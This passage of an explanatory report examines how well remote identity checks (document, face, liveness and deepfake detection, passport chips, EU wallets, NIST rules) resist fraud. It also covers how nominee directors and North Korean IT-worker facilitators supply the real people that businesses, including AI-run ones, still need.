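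The best document checker did far better than that. In *How Federal Benchmarking Exposed Real Separation in Identity Verification*, Microblink claims the top result for its own product, which accepted 0.88% of fakes and rejected 3.15% of genuine documents. Microblink says DHS counted a system as "high performing" if its error rates stayed below 10%. That standard is generous for security, since a system could accept almost one fake in ten and still meet it.

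Accounts differ on which documents this test used. Biometric Update mentions cards from Maryland and California, while Microblink's *Separating Signal from Noise* (2026) refers to more than 2,000 documents from 24 states. The difference matters because accuracy in the first round varied with the state that issued the card and the phone that photographed it.

Face matching did much better. Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones* reports that ten of the 16 systems DHS tested with 1,632 volunteers met every minimum standard. But according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*, the median system was 11 times as likely to accept an impostor who was demographically similar to the document's owner, and only seven of the 16 had acceptable error rates against such impostors. This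 test is more realistic because an identity thief can choose a similar victim. One vendor, Shufti, reported 50 false matches in 250,000 comparisons of similar people.

The liveness results fell between the other two. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* gives these figures:

| Type of liveness check | Systems tested | Stopped enough attacks | Accepted enough real people |
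|---|---|---|---|
| Active | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Passive | 12 | 1 | 8 |

Most of the passive systems were convenient for real users but too easy to fool. The exception was Paravision's system, which let through 1.7% of attacks, rejected fewer than 0.5% of real people and took 2.3 seconds. One active system let through no attacks but rejected about 6% of real people.

DHS doesn't name the products in its results. Vendors that did well have identified themselves, but the rest have a reason not to. If the map seller's bank bought its check from one of the others, neither the founder nor a bank supervisor could look up the score. The published results also cover each part of the check separately, and the liveness scores concern false faces shown to a camera, so readers can infer little from them about injected video.

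### Real people who fail the check

How often a check rejects real people matters as much as how often it catches fakes, because a check that rejected everyone would stop every false applicant. Howard and colleagues tested nine commercial passive liveness systems on pictures of 634 paid volunteers, taken with three phone models. The vendors had set their systems to reject about 1% of real people, and the researchers allowed up to 3%.

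Seven of the nine systems met the 3% limit in office lighting when a staff member guided each volunteer. Only four met it when volunteers took their own pictures with an automatic app, which is closer to opening an account at home. In poor light, one system met it. On one phone, another system rejected nobody in good light but 66% of people in poor light. On a different phone, it rejected only 4% in poor light. The US standards agency NIST tested passive liveness systems in 2023 but, according to Howard and colleagues, didn't examine the effects of lighting or automatic capture.

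Error rates were higher still in *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024), which tested complete services. For the study, a US government agency asked 3,991 people to verify themselves with each of five commercial services, using their own phones and identity cards. The best service rejected 10.5% of these genuine applicants, three others rejected between 14% and 16%, and the worst rejected 53.1%. One service rejected Black participants and people with darker skin significantly more often than it rejected participants overall.

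The volunteers photographed their cards in whatever light they had, so these rates probably reflect bad pictures as well as bad software. The agency collected the data in 2023 and 2024, and the products may have improved since. Neither study included attacks, so they can't show whether the stricter systems were also safer.

High rejection rates create a security problem. A service that turns away one honest customer in ten has to offer those people another route, such as a manual review or a visit in person, and a false applicant can ask for it too. FinCEN lists claims of repeated technical glitches and requests to switch to another means of communication during a check as possible warning signs. But many honest applicants also have technical trouble, so such a claim is weak evidence of fraud.

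### Software that looks for deepfakes

Some checks add a detector that analyses an image or video for traces of AI. Researchers usually score these detectors by AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen fake as more likely to be fake than a randomly chosen genuine item. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5.

For years, deepfake detectors achieved an AUC close to 1 on fakes that researchers made themselves. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on material that the public had flagged as suspicious during 2024, including 45 hours of video and 1,975 images. The AUC of freely available detectors fell by about half, in several cases to roughly the level of guessing. The best commercial detectors correctly classified 78% of videos, 82% of images and 89% of audio recordings. The audio figure is probably too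 high, because the study relied partly on commercial detectors to decide which recordings were fake.

These results describe products from December 2024, and both the fakes and the detectors have changed since. *Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on 232 images and 173 videos from political posts that appeared between 2018 and September 2025. The best detector from a university or government reached an AUC of about 0.75 on images and 0.74 on videos. Paid products generally did better than free ones, but also struggled with video.

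BitMind tested its own deepfake detector in *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (Miyachi and Uys, 2026). The April 2026 version reached an AUC of 0.822 on the Deepfake-Eval-2024 videos, slightly above the 0.79 of the best commercial product in the original study. But when the detector was set to raise a false alarm on only 1% of genuine videos, it caught just 24% of the fakes. The second result is much more useful to a bank, because AUC averages over every possible setting, including ones that would reject far too many customers for any bank to use.

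Miyachi and Uys argue that detectors fail mainly because they go out of date. They tested this by comparing successive versions of their own detector on fakes from generators that the oldest version had never seen in training. The AUC on video rose from 0.864 for the oldest version to 0.936 for the newest. If they are right, a bank that buys a good detector and does not update it for a year may end up with a poor one.

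None of this directly gives a failure rate for identity checks. Social media videos often contain several people, background music and captions, and each platform compresses them. A bank can insist on one face, its own app and a fresh recording, which should make detection easier. But an attacker has to fool the bank's detector, whereas someone who posts a fake video of a politician only has to fool viewers, so the bank may face fakes that are harder to detect.

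### Can human reviewers do better?

Banks often pass a case to an employee when the software is unsure, and in a video call with a notary, a human decides from the start. Research on human judgment is not very encouraging.

In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026), 1,768 people judged whether voice recordings were real. They recognised 71.2% of the fakes, almost the same as in a smaller study in 2021, but accepted only 64.1% of the real recordings, down from 72.7%. People had apparently become more suspicious without getting better at spotting fakes. A detection program was right about 94.5% of the time. If a bank phoned the map seller's founder to confirm an application, an employee with no other evidence might well take the real founder for a fake.

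People also seem to have difficulty recognizing AI-generated faces. *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs* states its main finding in its title. The study used AI images of celebrities and barred participants from using phones so that the pictures would be large enough to inspect. *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (Gray, Davis and colleagues, 2025) notes that people often judge synthetic faces to be more realistic than real ones. In its experiments, 283 people with exceptional face-recognition skills did better than 381 people with typical ability. A bank could therefore improve its reviews by choosing staff with these skills, though few people have them.

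There is still little evidence. *Recognition of real and artificial intelligence-generated faces* points out that only a few researchers have studied whether people can tell real faces from AI-generated ones. The task in these studies also differs from that of a German notary, who can question the founder as well as compare faces.

### Why most rejected applicants are real

Suppose a bank receives 1,000,000 account applications, of which 1,000 are false. Its identity check catches 95% of the false applications and wrongly rejects 1% of the real ones.

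| | False applicants | Real applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Check rejects | 950 | 9,990 |
| Check accepts | 50 | 989,010 |

Only about 9% of the 10,940 applicants this check rejects are false, because real applicants outnumber false ones by 999 to 1. An employee who reviewed the rejections would see more than ten real applicants for every false one, and might start to assume that the software was wrong.

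Error rates in actual tests can be much higher than in this example. A detector that caught 24% of false applicants, with the same false alarm rate, would miss 760 of the 1,000 and still reject 9,990 real people. A service that rejected 10.5% of real people, like the best one that Fatima and colleagues tested, would turn away about 105,000.

The example also shows why a single accuracy figure can mislead. The bank's check is right for 99.0% of applicants, but accepting everyone without checking would be right for 99.9% and catch nobody. When a test contains mostly fakes, rejecting everything scores well instead. *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) tested 36 detectors on 79 fake images and 21 real ones, and notes that a program that always answered "fake" would score 79%. It recommends that buyers check how often a detector wrongly flags genuine images as well as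 its overall accuracy. Several of the detectors ranked images well but classified them poorly at the settings their makers had chosen.

The same check is much more useful when false applicants make up a larger share of the people checked. If the bank first used other evidence to pick out 10,000 risky applications that included all 1,000 false ones, the check would still catch 950 of them but reject only 90 real people. More than nine in ten rejections would be correct.

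The example counts each applicant once, but a rejected applicant can try again. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, ten attempts would have a 40% chance of succeeding at least once. Attempts by the same person are unlikely to be fully independent, but a low error rate per attempt protects a bank only if it notices when the same face or document comes back. Repeated attempts are easier to detect in a single national register than across thousands of separate banks.

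### Accounts that criminals did open

The clearest official evidence of failure outside the laboratory is FinCEN's alert of November 2024, which draws on banks' suspicious activity reports. From 2023 onwards, banks increasingly reported suspected deepfakes, often altered or invented identity documents. FinCEN concluded that criminals had opened accounts with false identities, which they were suspected of making with AI, and had used the accounts to receive and launder money from other frauds.

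So some of these identities got past banks' checks. The alert doesn't give the number of accounts, the total number of attempts or a breakdown by type of check. Banks also only suspected that criminals had used AI, and may have been wrong in some cases. It would be a mistake to calculate a failure rate from this evidence.

According to FinCEN, banks often discovered the fakes by looking again at documents they had already accepted. In some cases, a search could reveal that the customer's photograph matched one in an online gallery of AI-made faces. Other accounts attracted attention by their behaviour, and FinCEN lists several possible warning signs:

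- someone uses the account from an internet address that doesn't fit the customer's profile
- a new account makes a rapid series of transactions
- several similar accounts appear to act together
- money leaves immediately after it arrives, in ways that are hard to reverse

An honest AI-run business could show the first three signs. The map seller's software might run on a server in another country, place orders within seconds of a sale, and share its design with the founder's other companies. FinCEN says no single sign is proof of wrongdoing. A bank that applied the list mechanically would probably question many legitimate AI-run businesses and might miss a false one that traded slowly.

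Identity companies publish much larger numbers, but these mostly count attempts. Chandra and colleagues cite a report by the verification company Sumsub, which found a fourfold rise in deepfakes detected in fraud between 2023 and 2024. A detected deepfake has usually failed. The rise might mean that criminals tried more often, that detection improved or that the company checked more people. A bank can't tell from it how many fakes got through, and the company may never learn of those unless a client later discovers and reports them.

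Vendors' claims about their own accuracy need similar caution. *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026) explains that vendors often test on private collections of files, so outsiders can't reproduce the results or compare products. This argument is sound, although the paper promotes a vendor and favors an independent ranking that the vendor's product leads. The paper also reports that the top product in that ranking has changed three times in five editions, so a buyer who relied on an old result might choose the wrong product.

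FinCEN cites news reports of the best-known deepfake fraud, in which a finance worker paid out $25 million after a video call with a fake chief financial officer. The case shows how convincing a deepfake can be to a person who thinks he recognises a colleague. It doesn't show how well a bank's onboarding works, because the criminals didn't need to pass a document check, a face match or a liveness check.

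### Do the results apply to directors and business accounts?

The DHS tests and the study by Fatima and colleagues used members of the public with personal identity cards. FinCEN's alert connects the false accounts with crimes including cheque, credit card, loan and unemployment fraud, but doesn't state how many of the accounts belonged to companies. Anyone who wants an error rate for directors or control persons has to estimate it from these other settings.

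The DHS results are a reasonable guide to checks with the same parts, such as the UK's identity app for directors, which also relies on a document and a face. Its designers face the same conflict between stopping fakes and accepting real people. The applicants are somewhat different, though. Many company directors are 46 or over, and active liveness checks in the first DHS round wrongly rejected 20% of people in that age group, compared with 9% of people aged 18 to 45. UK directors can also use a biometric passport, which may be harder to forge than the American cards in the DHS tests.

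A mistake about a director can also do more damage than a mistake about a customer opening one personal account, because a false person who obtains a UK director's personal code can use it for any number of companies. Banks and suppliers may also trust the register entry because it shows the director as verified. If a bank then examines the same forged document with similar software, its check adds less protection than an independent one would.

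In the US, the accuracy of face and liveness checks may not matter for some roles that a human must fill. The IRS's guidance describes no face check for the responsible party, and a bank that accepts a photocopied driving licence may never see the control person on camera. The bank then depends on the document and any database lookup it makes. Document checks had the worst results in the DHS rally, and neither DHS nor Fatima and colleagues published a score for database lookups.

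## Which identity checks are hard to forge?

The document checks that did worst in the US government's tests rely on photographs of identity cards, and AI can improve a forger's photographs. Some other checks don't depend on how a face or document looks, so better fake images don't weaken them. The most widespread of these uses the chip in a modern passport.

### What a passport chip proves

The chip carries a digital signature, a number that the issuing state calculates from the passport's data with a secret key. The state publishes a matching public key, which lets anyone verify the signature but not produce one. The International Civil Aviation Organization, known as ICAO, sets the standard for these passports and describes a chain of two signatures. If the map seller's founder opened a bank account with a chip passport, the chain would work like this:

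1. The state's central authority signs a certificate for the office that issues passports.
2. That office signs the data on the founder's chip with its own secret key.
3. The bank's app reads the chip and verifies the office's signature.
4. The app verifies the office's certificate with the central authority's public key, which shows that the office belongs to the state.

Verification fails if someone changes even one character on a passport's chip. An image generator can draw a convincing passport page in any name, but it can't calculate the chip's digital signature without the state's secret key.

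The signature proves that the data are genuine, but not that the original chip is present. ICAO requires every chip passport to carry a signature but lets each state decide whether to add protection against copied chips. A copied chip would still hold the rightful owner's photograph, so the bank also has to compare that photograph with the applicant. *Identity Assurance Level Requirements*, from the US standards agency NIST, likewise requires a service that has verified a passport's signature to confirm separately that the passport belongs to the applicant, for example by comparing faces or posting a code to a verified address. The chip therefore lets the bank detect a forged document, but an impostor could still use a deepfake to attack the face comparison.

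A passport's digital signature doesn't help if the state issued the passport to the wrong person. *Understanding Public Key Infrastructure (PKI) in Passport Management*, a guide from the industry body Secure Identity Alliance, calls this a "Falsely Obtained Genuine" passport. Only better checks at the passport office can prevent it.

A bank also needs a rule for chips that don't respond. ICAO advises border officers to consider whether the passport should have a working chip and whether someone has damaged it. An app that accepted a photograph of the passport page instead would lose the chip's protection. At the middle of NIST's three assurance levels, one passport with a verified signature is enough evidence. If the service can't verify the signature, it must treat the passport as weaker evidence and ask for a second document.

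Reading a chip remotely requires the applicant to have a passport with a chip and a phone with NFC, the short-range radio used for contactless payments. ICAO's *ePassport Basics* counts over 1 billion such passports in circulation, so most people in the world probably don't have one. An American founder with only an ordinary driving licence would have no chip to read.

### Identity cards and phone wallets

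Many national identity cards have a chip with its own secret key, which the holder unlocks with a PIN. A bank's system sends the card a new number and the card signs it, so a recording of an earlier exchange can't be reused to pass the check. A mobile driving licence works in a similar way. The state signs the licence data, and the phone uses its own key to show that the state issued the licence to that phone.

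NIST lets a service rely on credentials like these without comparing faces, as long as the holder unlocks them during the identity check. This leaves no face comparison for a deepfake to fool. A thief would need both the card or phone and the means to unlock it.

The EU digital identity wallet is an app that puts several such credentials on one phone. According to Legal 500's *European Digital Identity Wallets* (2026), EU law gave every member state until December 24, 2026 to provide at least one. Wallets must meet the "high" level of assurance. Using one is voluntary, and the holder can disclose a single fact, such as being over 18, without showing a full identity document. The law also provides for company wallets, which, like an electronic seal, could show which company is applying without showing that a human approved the application.

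By mid-September, only three of the 27 EU countries had delivered a wallet, according to Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026). Accounts differ on which three. *България и още две държави в ЕС няма да изпълнят крайния срок*, from the Bulgarian news site Mediapool, names Italy, France and Denmark as the countries with working wallets. Biometric Update's *EUDI Wallet deadline nears as Europe’s rollout picture remains uneven* puts Italy, France and Finland furthest ahead. Mediapool also claims that only three countries will miss the deadline, which seems to be a mistake. On December 2, Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026) quoted a senior Latvian official who expected practically no country to meet the deadline.

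The official said the European Commission was still working on the certification requirements. In November the Commission's public list included no certified national wallets, according to Biometric Update's *EUDI Wallets on track for uneven launch and hesitant relying parties*, and one industry expert thought certification might take until late 2027. A wallet can therefore be available to the public before anyone has certified its security.

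The table combines these accounts with bb.lv's *Цифровые документы в телефоне откладываются* (2026) on Latvia and two Biometric Update articles, *Romania sets January 14 launch for national EUDI Wallet* and *Germany’s EUDI Wallet push highlights Europe’s implementation gap*. Some positions date from September and may have changed.

| Country | Reported position |
|---|---|
| Italy, France | Available |
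| Denmark, Finland | Available or close to it; accounts differ |
| Croatia | Slightly behind the leaders in September |
| Romania | Test version planned for December 22, public launch for January 14, 2027 |
| Germany | Launch planned for January 2, 2027, without qualified signatures |
| Latvia | First half of 2027; full certification in late 2027 or early 2028 |
| Greece, Slovakia | Private testing in September |
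| Netherlands | Late 2027, after an unsuccessful pilot |
| Bulgaria | Still working on the legislation |
| Sweden | 2028 at the earliest |

A wallet is only as reliable as the identity check done at enrolment. Romania will let people with the new electronic identity card enrol remotely using its chip and PIN, while those with older cards must wait until the second quarter of 2027 and enrol in person. In Germany, a panel of technical experts objected to a clause in a draft law that would let a ministry approve more ways to verify identity. They fear it could bring back identification by video call, which German healthcare phased out over security and access concerns. Someone who passed a weak video check under a false identity would get a wallet that produces valid signatures.

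Germany has budgeted €79.3 million for its wallet through 2026, and the wallet is free to use. People without a smartphone will need another route. Banks in the EU must accept wallets from July 2027, according to Mediapool, but a business with no registration in a member state can't sign up to accept them. The map seller's American bank might therefore be unable to accept a German founder's wallet, however secure it was. Wallets also carry a privacy risk, because businesses that receive signed credentials could combine their records to track someone across services, according to a study for Germany's consumer federation.

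### NIST's rules on forged video

Many applicants will have neither a chip nor a wallet, so banks will keep using cameras. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (July 2025) set requirements for these checks. The guidelines are mainly for US federal agencies' online services and don't bind the map seller's bank, though it could choose a supplier that follows them.

NIST's *Identity Proofing Requirements*, the chapter with the detailed rules, accepts that every kind of remote check is vulnerable to injected media in some way, and that comparing faces doesn't prevent it. A service that follows the guidelines has to:

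- look for signs that a video comes from software instead of a real camera
- analyse every image and video for manipulation, with tools that it has tested on both forged and genuine material
- exchange all data over a channel that protects it and authenticates the service
- include unpredictable requests in video calls, such as asking the applicant to pass an object in front of their face

The guidelines also allow a service to accept up to 10% of fraudulent documents and reject up to 10% of genuine ones, about the same generous standard as in the DHS tests. These limits don't apply to chips, because a signature is either valid or not. In tests that follow the international standard ISO/IEC 30107-3, fewer than 7% of attempts to show the camera a false face may succeed.

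NIST requires an identity-checking service to record how many fakes its analysis missed in tests and to give clients the figure on request, but it sets no maximum error rate for detecting forged or injected media. Europe has a separate specification, CEN/TS 18099, for testing defences against injected video. Biometric Update reports that suppliers are arranging assessments against it. A bank should ask for results from both kinds of test.

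Stricter camera checks will also turn away some honest people, particularly those with old or modified phones. To limit the harm, NIST requires that the face-matching error rate for any demographic group be at most 25% worse than the overall rate. For example, a system that wrongly rejects 0.6% of all applicants may wrongly reject no more than 0.75% of any one group. NIST also recommends that services offer a "trusted referee", a trained person who can consider unusual circumstances. Its examples of people who may need one include disabled and older people, homeless people, and those without a bank account or the required documents.

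### Records and letters

A synthetic identity is hard to sustain if the bank compares it with records the applicant didn't supply. NIST's *Threats and Security Considerations* recommends this comparison, along with a face comparison and a search of death records, which NIST makes compulsory. But a match doesn't prove that the applicant is the person in the record, because someone who enters a living stranger's details will match every record.

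To counter this, NIST requires the service to notify the person named after each successful check, at a verified postal address or phone number, and explain how to dispute it. If somebody named a stranger as the map seller's control person, the notice might be the first the stranger heard of the company. NIST acknowledges that post is slow and that relatives can intercept it, but a fraudster who used hundreds of names would have to intercept hundreds of letters.

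A service may also compare an applicant's face with the faces of everyone it has already enrolled, which can reveal one person using several names. NIST allows one false match per 1,000 searches, so a service that enrolled a million people could wrongly flag up to 1,000 of them. For this reason, NIST requires a human review before the service refuses anyone. The service also has to keep a large collection of faces, which someone could steal.

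Lookups cause the most trouble for people whose records are missing or out of date, such as those who have recently moved or changed their name. A founder from abroad may have good records at home that an American bank can't search.

### Checking again, and meeting in person

Each of these checks verifies the applicant only on the day it is done. The founder might pass and then give the account to someone else, or withdraw from the company as Bayern proposes. A repeated check could reveal this if the founder no longer cooperates. NIST requires each service to have a policy on when it will verify someone again but doesn't set an interval. American banks have been able to repeat checks less often since February 2026, when FinCEN let them stop identifying a company's owners again for each new account.

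If a document and chip check cost $0.30, repeating it every month would cost $3.60 a year per person. Wrongly rejecting honest people would be a bigger problem than that cost. NIST lets face matching fail for up to 1% of genuine users. At that rate, a founder who took 12 monthly checks would have an 11% chance of failing at least one, if failures were independent. A business that lost access to its account after each failed check would find this hard to tolerate, so it makes more sense to repeat the check when something changes, such as the control person or the pattern of payments.

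An in-person meeting has no video feed for an attacker to replace. Staff can handle the document, and NIST requires training in recognising coercion and a discreet way to report it. NIST's highest level, IAL3, calls for a supervised on-site check. SpruceID's *What Is NIST IAL3?* says remote methods alone can't fully meet it, while NextgenID (2026) says a supervised remote session can count if the service sets it up correctly. Both companies sell identity technology.

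In-person identity checks require offices, staff and travel, and they are hardest on founders who live abroad or have a disability. Latvia has promised to keep public services available in person after it introduces its wallet, but the responsible official told bb.lv that this may not apply to entrepreneurs. EU law also prevents company registers from requiring every online founder to appear in person. In-person checks are therefore more likely to remain as a second step for doubtful applications than to return for everyone.

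The table compares how well these checks work against different kinds of false applicant. A paid front is a real person who lends their name for money.

| Check | Forged document | Injected video of a face | Stolen identity | Paid front |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip signature alone | Stops it | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Chip with face match and liveness check | Stops it | Depends on the liveness check | Usually stops it | No effect |
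| Wallet or card that the holder unlocks | Stops it | No face for it to imitate | Stops it unless the thief can unlock the device | No effect |
| Record lookup | Catches invented people | No effect | Catches it only if the victim has died | No effect |
| Notice to a verified address | No effect | May alert the victim | May alert the victim | No effect |
| Meeting in person | Usually stops it | Stops it | Usually stops it | May reveal coercion |

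### A genuine person who isn't in charge

Suppose the map seller's owner pays a student $200 to pose as its control person. The student has a real passport, the signature is valid and the face matches. The student answers the notice sent by post and is willing to visit a branch. Every check gives the correct result, but the bank has the wrong person, because the student doesn't know what the software does and has never seen the profits.

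NIST treats identity checks as a way to establish that the claimed identity exists and belongs to the applicant. They aren't designed to detect whether the applicant controls a business, and the state that signed the passport has no knowledge of that.

A bank that wanted evidence of control would have to find out other things, such as who receives the profits, who can change the software's instructions, and who holds the server passwords. It could also ask the control person to explain a recent order, or to pause the software's payments during the call. An owner could prepare the student for this, but only by giving the student real access to the system, and an owner may hesitate to give a stranger that much power over the business. The questions would also reveal an honest founder who has stopped paying attention and no longer understands the software.

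### Does better identification just move the problem?

Criminals who can't forge an identity may use a real person's instead. They might pay someone to be a director, rent a bank account from its holder, or threaten someone into opening one. A money mule lets others move money through their account, sometimes without realising that it comes from crime. The argument is that chips and wallets won't reduce the number of false owners much, because criminals will switch to recruiting real people.

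Part of this is arithmetic, because blocking forgeries raises the share of accounts opened through paid fronts even if no criminal changes methods. Suppose criminals open 1,000 accounts a year, 800 with forged documents and 200 in the names of people they have paid. If a chip check stops 95% of the forgeries, 40 forged accounts remain, and the share opened through paid fronts rises from 20% to 83% (200 of 240). If criminals then used paid fronts to replace 200 of the 760 blocked accounts, they would have 440 accounts, 400 of them through paid fronts. Paid fronts would have replaced forgery as the main method, but criminals would still have fewer than half as many accounts as before.

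A rising share of mules is therefore poor evidence that better credentials have failed. To test whether they have failed, researchers would need to count both forged and borrowed identities before and after a country introduced chip checks.

Official sources show that identity borrowing happens, but not how much better checks increase it. Companies House listed front directors among the common abuses of its register in 2026, when many directors had yet to verify their identities, so the practice doesn't depend on strong credentials. NIST lists deception and coercion as a separate threat, and gives the example of someone who hands identity documents to an attacker posing as a potential employer. It suggests countering this threat with trained staff, notices, public information and in-person meetings. It doesn't suggest chips or liveness checks for this threat, or estimate how common it is.

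FinCEN's alert on deepfakes indirectly supports the argument, because criminals used the false accounts just as they would use a money mule's. If banks blocked such accounts, some of those criminals would presumably look for mules instead.

Recruiting people is harder to scale than generating faces, because each recruit wants money, may talk to the police and can take whatever is in the account. That should limit how many accounts criminals can open, but it limits the number of companies much less, since most of the rules allow one willing person to serve many companies.

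Wallets could make it easier for a front to lend their identity. A bank that compares a live face with a passport photograph needs the front to appear for each check. With a wallet, the front could approve requests from home, or give the phone and its PIN to the business's real owner. Adding a face check for directors and control persons would make it harder for someone else to use the phone, but it would bring back the deepfake problem and worry privacy campaigners. Mediapool reports that the digital rights group EDRi has already objected to draft wallet rules that would require facial recognition.

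A borrowed identity at least leads investigators to a living person, who may be able to say who paid them. That person may also be a victim. Someone who signed under threat, or who thought they were applying for a job, may be the only human named in the company's records when the fines arrive.

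## How many people would an AI-run business need?

The student who poses as the map seller's control person could do the same for many other companies, because US law doesn't limit how many one person may serve. Other countries do set limits, and a bank may become suspicious long before any legal limit applies. The number of people an owner needs therefore depends on how many companies each person can serve and whether one person can fill several roles in the same company.

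### The counting rule

Suppose an owner has k companies that each need one person in a certain role, and one person may fill that role for up to c companies. The owner needs k/c people, rounded up. Without such a limit, one person is enough for any number of companies.

| Limit per person | People for 1 company | People for 100 companies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| 20 companies | 1 | 5 |
| 10 companies | 1 | 10 |

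The limit of 20 matches India's cap on directorships. The limit of 10 is only a guess at how many businesses one person can control before a bank might ask why, and banks will differ.

If each company needs two directors, the rule applies to director posts rather than companies. A hundred companies would have 200 posts, so if each person can hold at most 20, the companies need at least 10 people. A single company still needs two people, because one person cannot fill both posts.

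Most businesses have more than one role that a human must fill. Suppose one person may be a director of 20 companies, the control person of 10, and the communications contact for any number. A hundred companies would then need 5 directors, 10 control persons and 1 contact.

- If one person may hold every role, the total is the largest of these numbers, which is 10. Each person takes ten companies and fills all three roles in them.
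- If different people must hold each role, the total is the sum, which is 16.

One company would need one person if the same person can fill every role, and three if each role needs a different person. The lower number usually applies, because most of the rules let people combine roles. Argentina's government bill is an exception, because a sole administrator normally needs a substitute.

The count covers only the people an owner has to find, not the staff of a registered agent.

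### The legal minimum and the number that avoids notice

An owner of 100 Delaware companies can legally fill every human role alone. If banks became suspicious of anyone who controlled more than ten companies, an owner who wanted to avoid questions would need nine more people, even though the law wouldn't require them.

An honest owner doesn't need the extra people. A landlord can properly put each of 100 buildings in its own company and explain this to the bank. The owner of 100 software-run map shops could do the same, though a cautious bank might still refuse the business. The higher number therefore matters mainly to owners who can't risk answering the bank's questions truthfully.

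Neither number shows how many people it would take to supervise the software. Suppose a person works 2,000 hours a year and each company needs one hour of attention a week. That person can supervise 38 companies, so 100 companies need three people. If each company needs only two hours a year, for signatures and the occasional question from a bank, one person can serve 1,000. A director who takes seriously the duty to monitor the business is closer to the hour a week, while someone who only lends a name is closer to the two hours a year.

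### Twenty-eight directors for 21,500 companies

One nominee director can serve hundreds or even thousands of companies. In November 2012, an investigation led by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ), with the Guardian and the BBC, identified 28 nominee directors who fronted more than 21,500 companies, an average of about 768 each (Center for Public Integrity, *Secrecy for Sale*, 2012). ICIJ's *Faux Corporate Directors Stand in for Fraudsters, Despots and Spies* reports that the busiest nominees fronted as many as 4,000 companies each.

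Someone who worked 2,000 hours a year would have had about two and a half hours a year for each of 768 companies, or half an hour for each of 4,000. That is enough time to sign papers but not to run the companies. KUNC's *The 38-Year-Old Woman Who Controls More Than 1,200 Companies* (2012) describes a nominee who, for years, signed batches of company papers that a courier brought her, in return for cash. The UK register listed 12 addresses for her, and none was a real home.

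ICIJ found a Panamanian firm that promised its clients nominees who would be "completely ignorant" of the company's affairs, and nominees who charged as little as $90. At that price, an owner willing to use nominees could hire a real person as director for each of 100 companies for $9,000.

These ratios measure how many companies one nominee can serve, not the size of any one business, because the nominees worked for many unrelated owners. Reporters also found these nominees partly because their names kept recurring. Nominees with only a few companies each would have attracted less attention, so the average number of companies per nominee across the trade may be much lower.

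With a limit of 20 companies per person, the 21,500 companies would have needed at least 1,075 directors, about 38 times as many as they had. But the history of Sark, a small island in the English Channel, suggests that a cap in one country may only move the trade in nominee directorships elsewhere. ICIJ reports that Sark's 600 inhabitants once held 15,000 directorships, an average of 25 each. After the British government cracked down, many of the island's nominees moved to places such as Cyprus, Mauritius and the United Arab Emirates and continued to act as directors there.

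Some of the people named may not have consented. ICIJ linked hundreds of companies to the names of two men in Latvia. One, an insurance broker, denied knowing about the companies. Reporters couldn't find the other, but a woman who said she knew him described him as a half-blind vagrant. This happened well before convincing deepfakes existed, so a register that only records names can go wrong without a sophisticated forgery.

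### What North Korea's remote workers still need people for

North Korea has thousands of state-controlled IT workers who take remote jobs at foreign companies under other people's names. US prosecutions of their helpers, known as facilitators, show which tasks still needed a human after a stolen identity had passed an employer's checks. The workers were applying for jobs, not forming companies, so the cases are only a partial guide to AI-run businesses.

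Christina Chapman of Arizona helped workers get jobs at 309 US companies under 68 stolen identities, according to the IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025). She kept employers' laptops at her home so the work seemed to come from the US, shipped 49 devices abroad, and received wages in her own bank accounts. A judge sentenced her to 102 months in prison.

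Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang of New Jersey did more of the work a hidden business owner would need. The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* reports that they created three shell companies with no employees or operations. The companies' financial accounts received millions of dollars from employers. Six people in the US, including the Wangs, received nearly $700,000 for their part in the scheme. *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms* (Greig, 2026) reports that prosecutors allege in an October 2026 indictment that another shell company was run by an American, but they have yet to prove it.

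Oleksandr Didenko, a Ukrainian, managed as many as 871 identities through his website. His clients used money transmitters, so they didn't have to open a US bank account in person. But he still had to pay people in Virginia, Tennessee and California to keep computers in their homes, according to the Justice Department's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in ‘Laptop Farm’ Scheme That Generated Income*.

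| Case | People in the US | Identities | US employers | Employers per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chapman | 1 | 68 | 309 | 309 |
| The Wangs | 6 | More than 80 | More than 100 | About 17 |
| Didenko | Hosts of at least 3 sites | Up to 871 | 40 | About 13 or fewer |

The ratios vary too much to give a reliable number of people per business. They are also based on jobs totalled over several years, and investigators may not have found every helper. But all three schemes relied on people in the US, however many identities they had.

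Some tasks required the helper to appear in person. In another case, three men pleaded guilty after lending the workers their identities, and two of them took drug tests for the workers, according to the Justice Department. One man received at least $51,397, and the other two earned about $3,450 and $4,500.

When a judge sentenced Chapman, FBI official Roman Rozhavsky said that even North Korea couldn't succeed without willing Americans. The Didenko case supports him, though officials who announce a sentence have a reason to stress the helper's importance. In Help Net Security's *FBI raids 40+ laptop farms helping North Korea pocket US tech salaries* (2026), the security firm CrowdStrike says people in the US solve physical, financial and legal problems for the workers by receiving the employer's equipment, defeating fraud controls that check location, and getting through identity verification.

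The map seller wouldn't face all of these problems. No employer sends it a laptop, and its software can lawfully run on an American server. Unlike a North Korean worker, an ordinary owner can use their own name. A business that sold printed maps would still need someone to handle stock and deliveries, though it could hire a warehouse. One that sold digital maps might have no physical tasks, so the North Korean cases probably overstate how many people it would need.

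### Better detection increased the number of helpers

The same cases show how trying to avoid notice can raise the number of people needed. The FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (2026) warns that the workers now use more laptop farms (homes where facilitators keep employers' computers running) with fewer laptops in each. Losing one home then does less damage. The results of four sets of searches fit this description.

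| Search | Places | Devices seized | Average per place |
|---|---|---|---|
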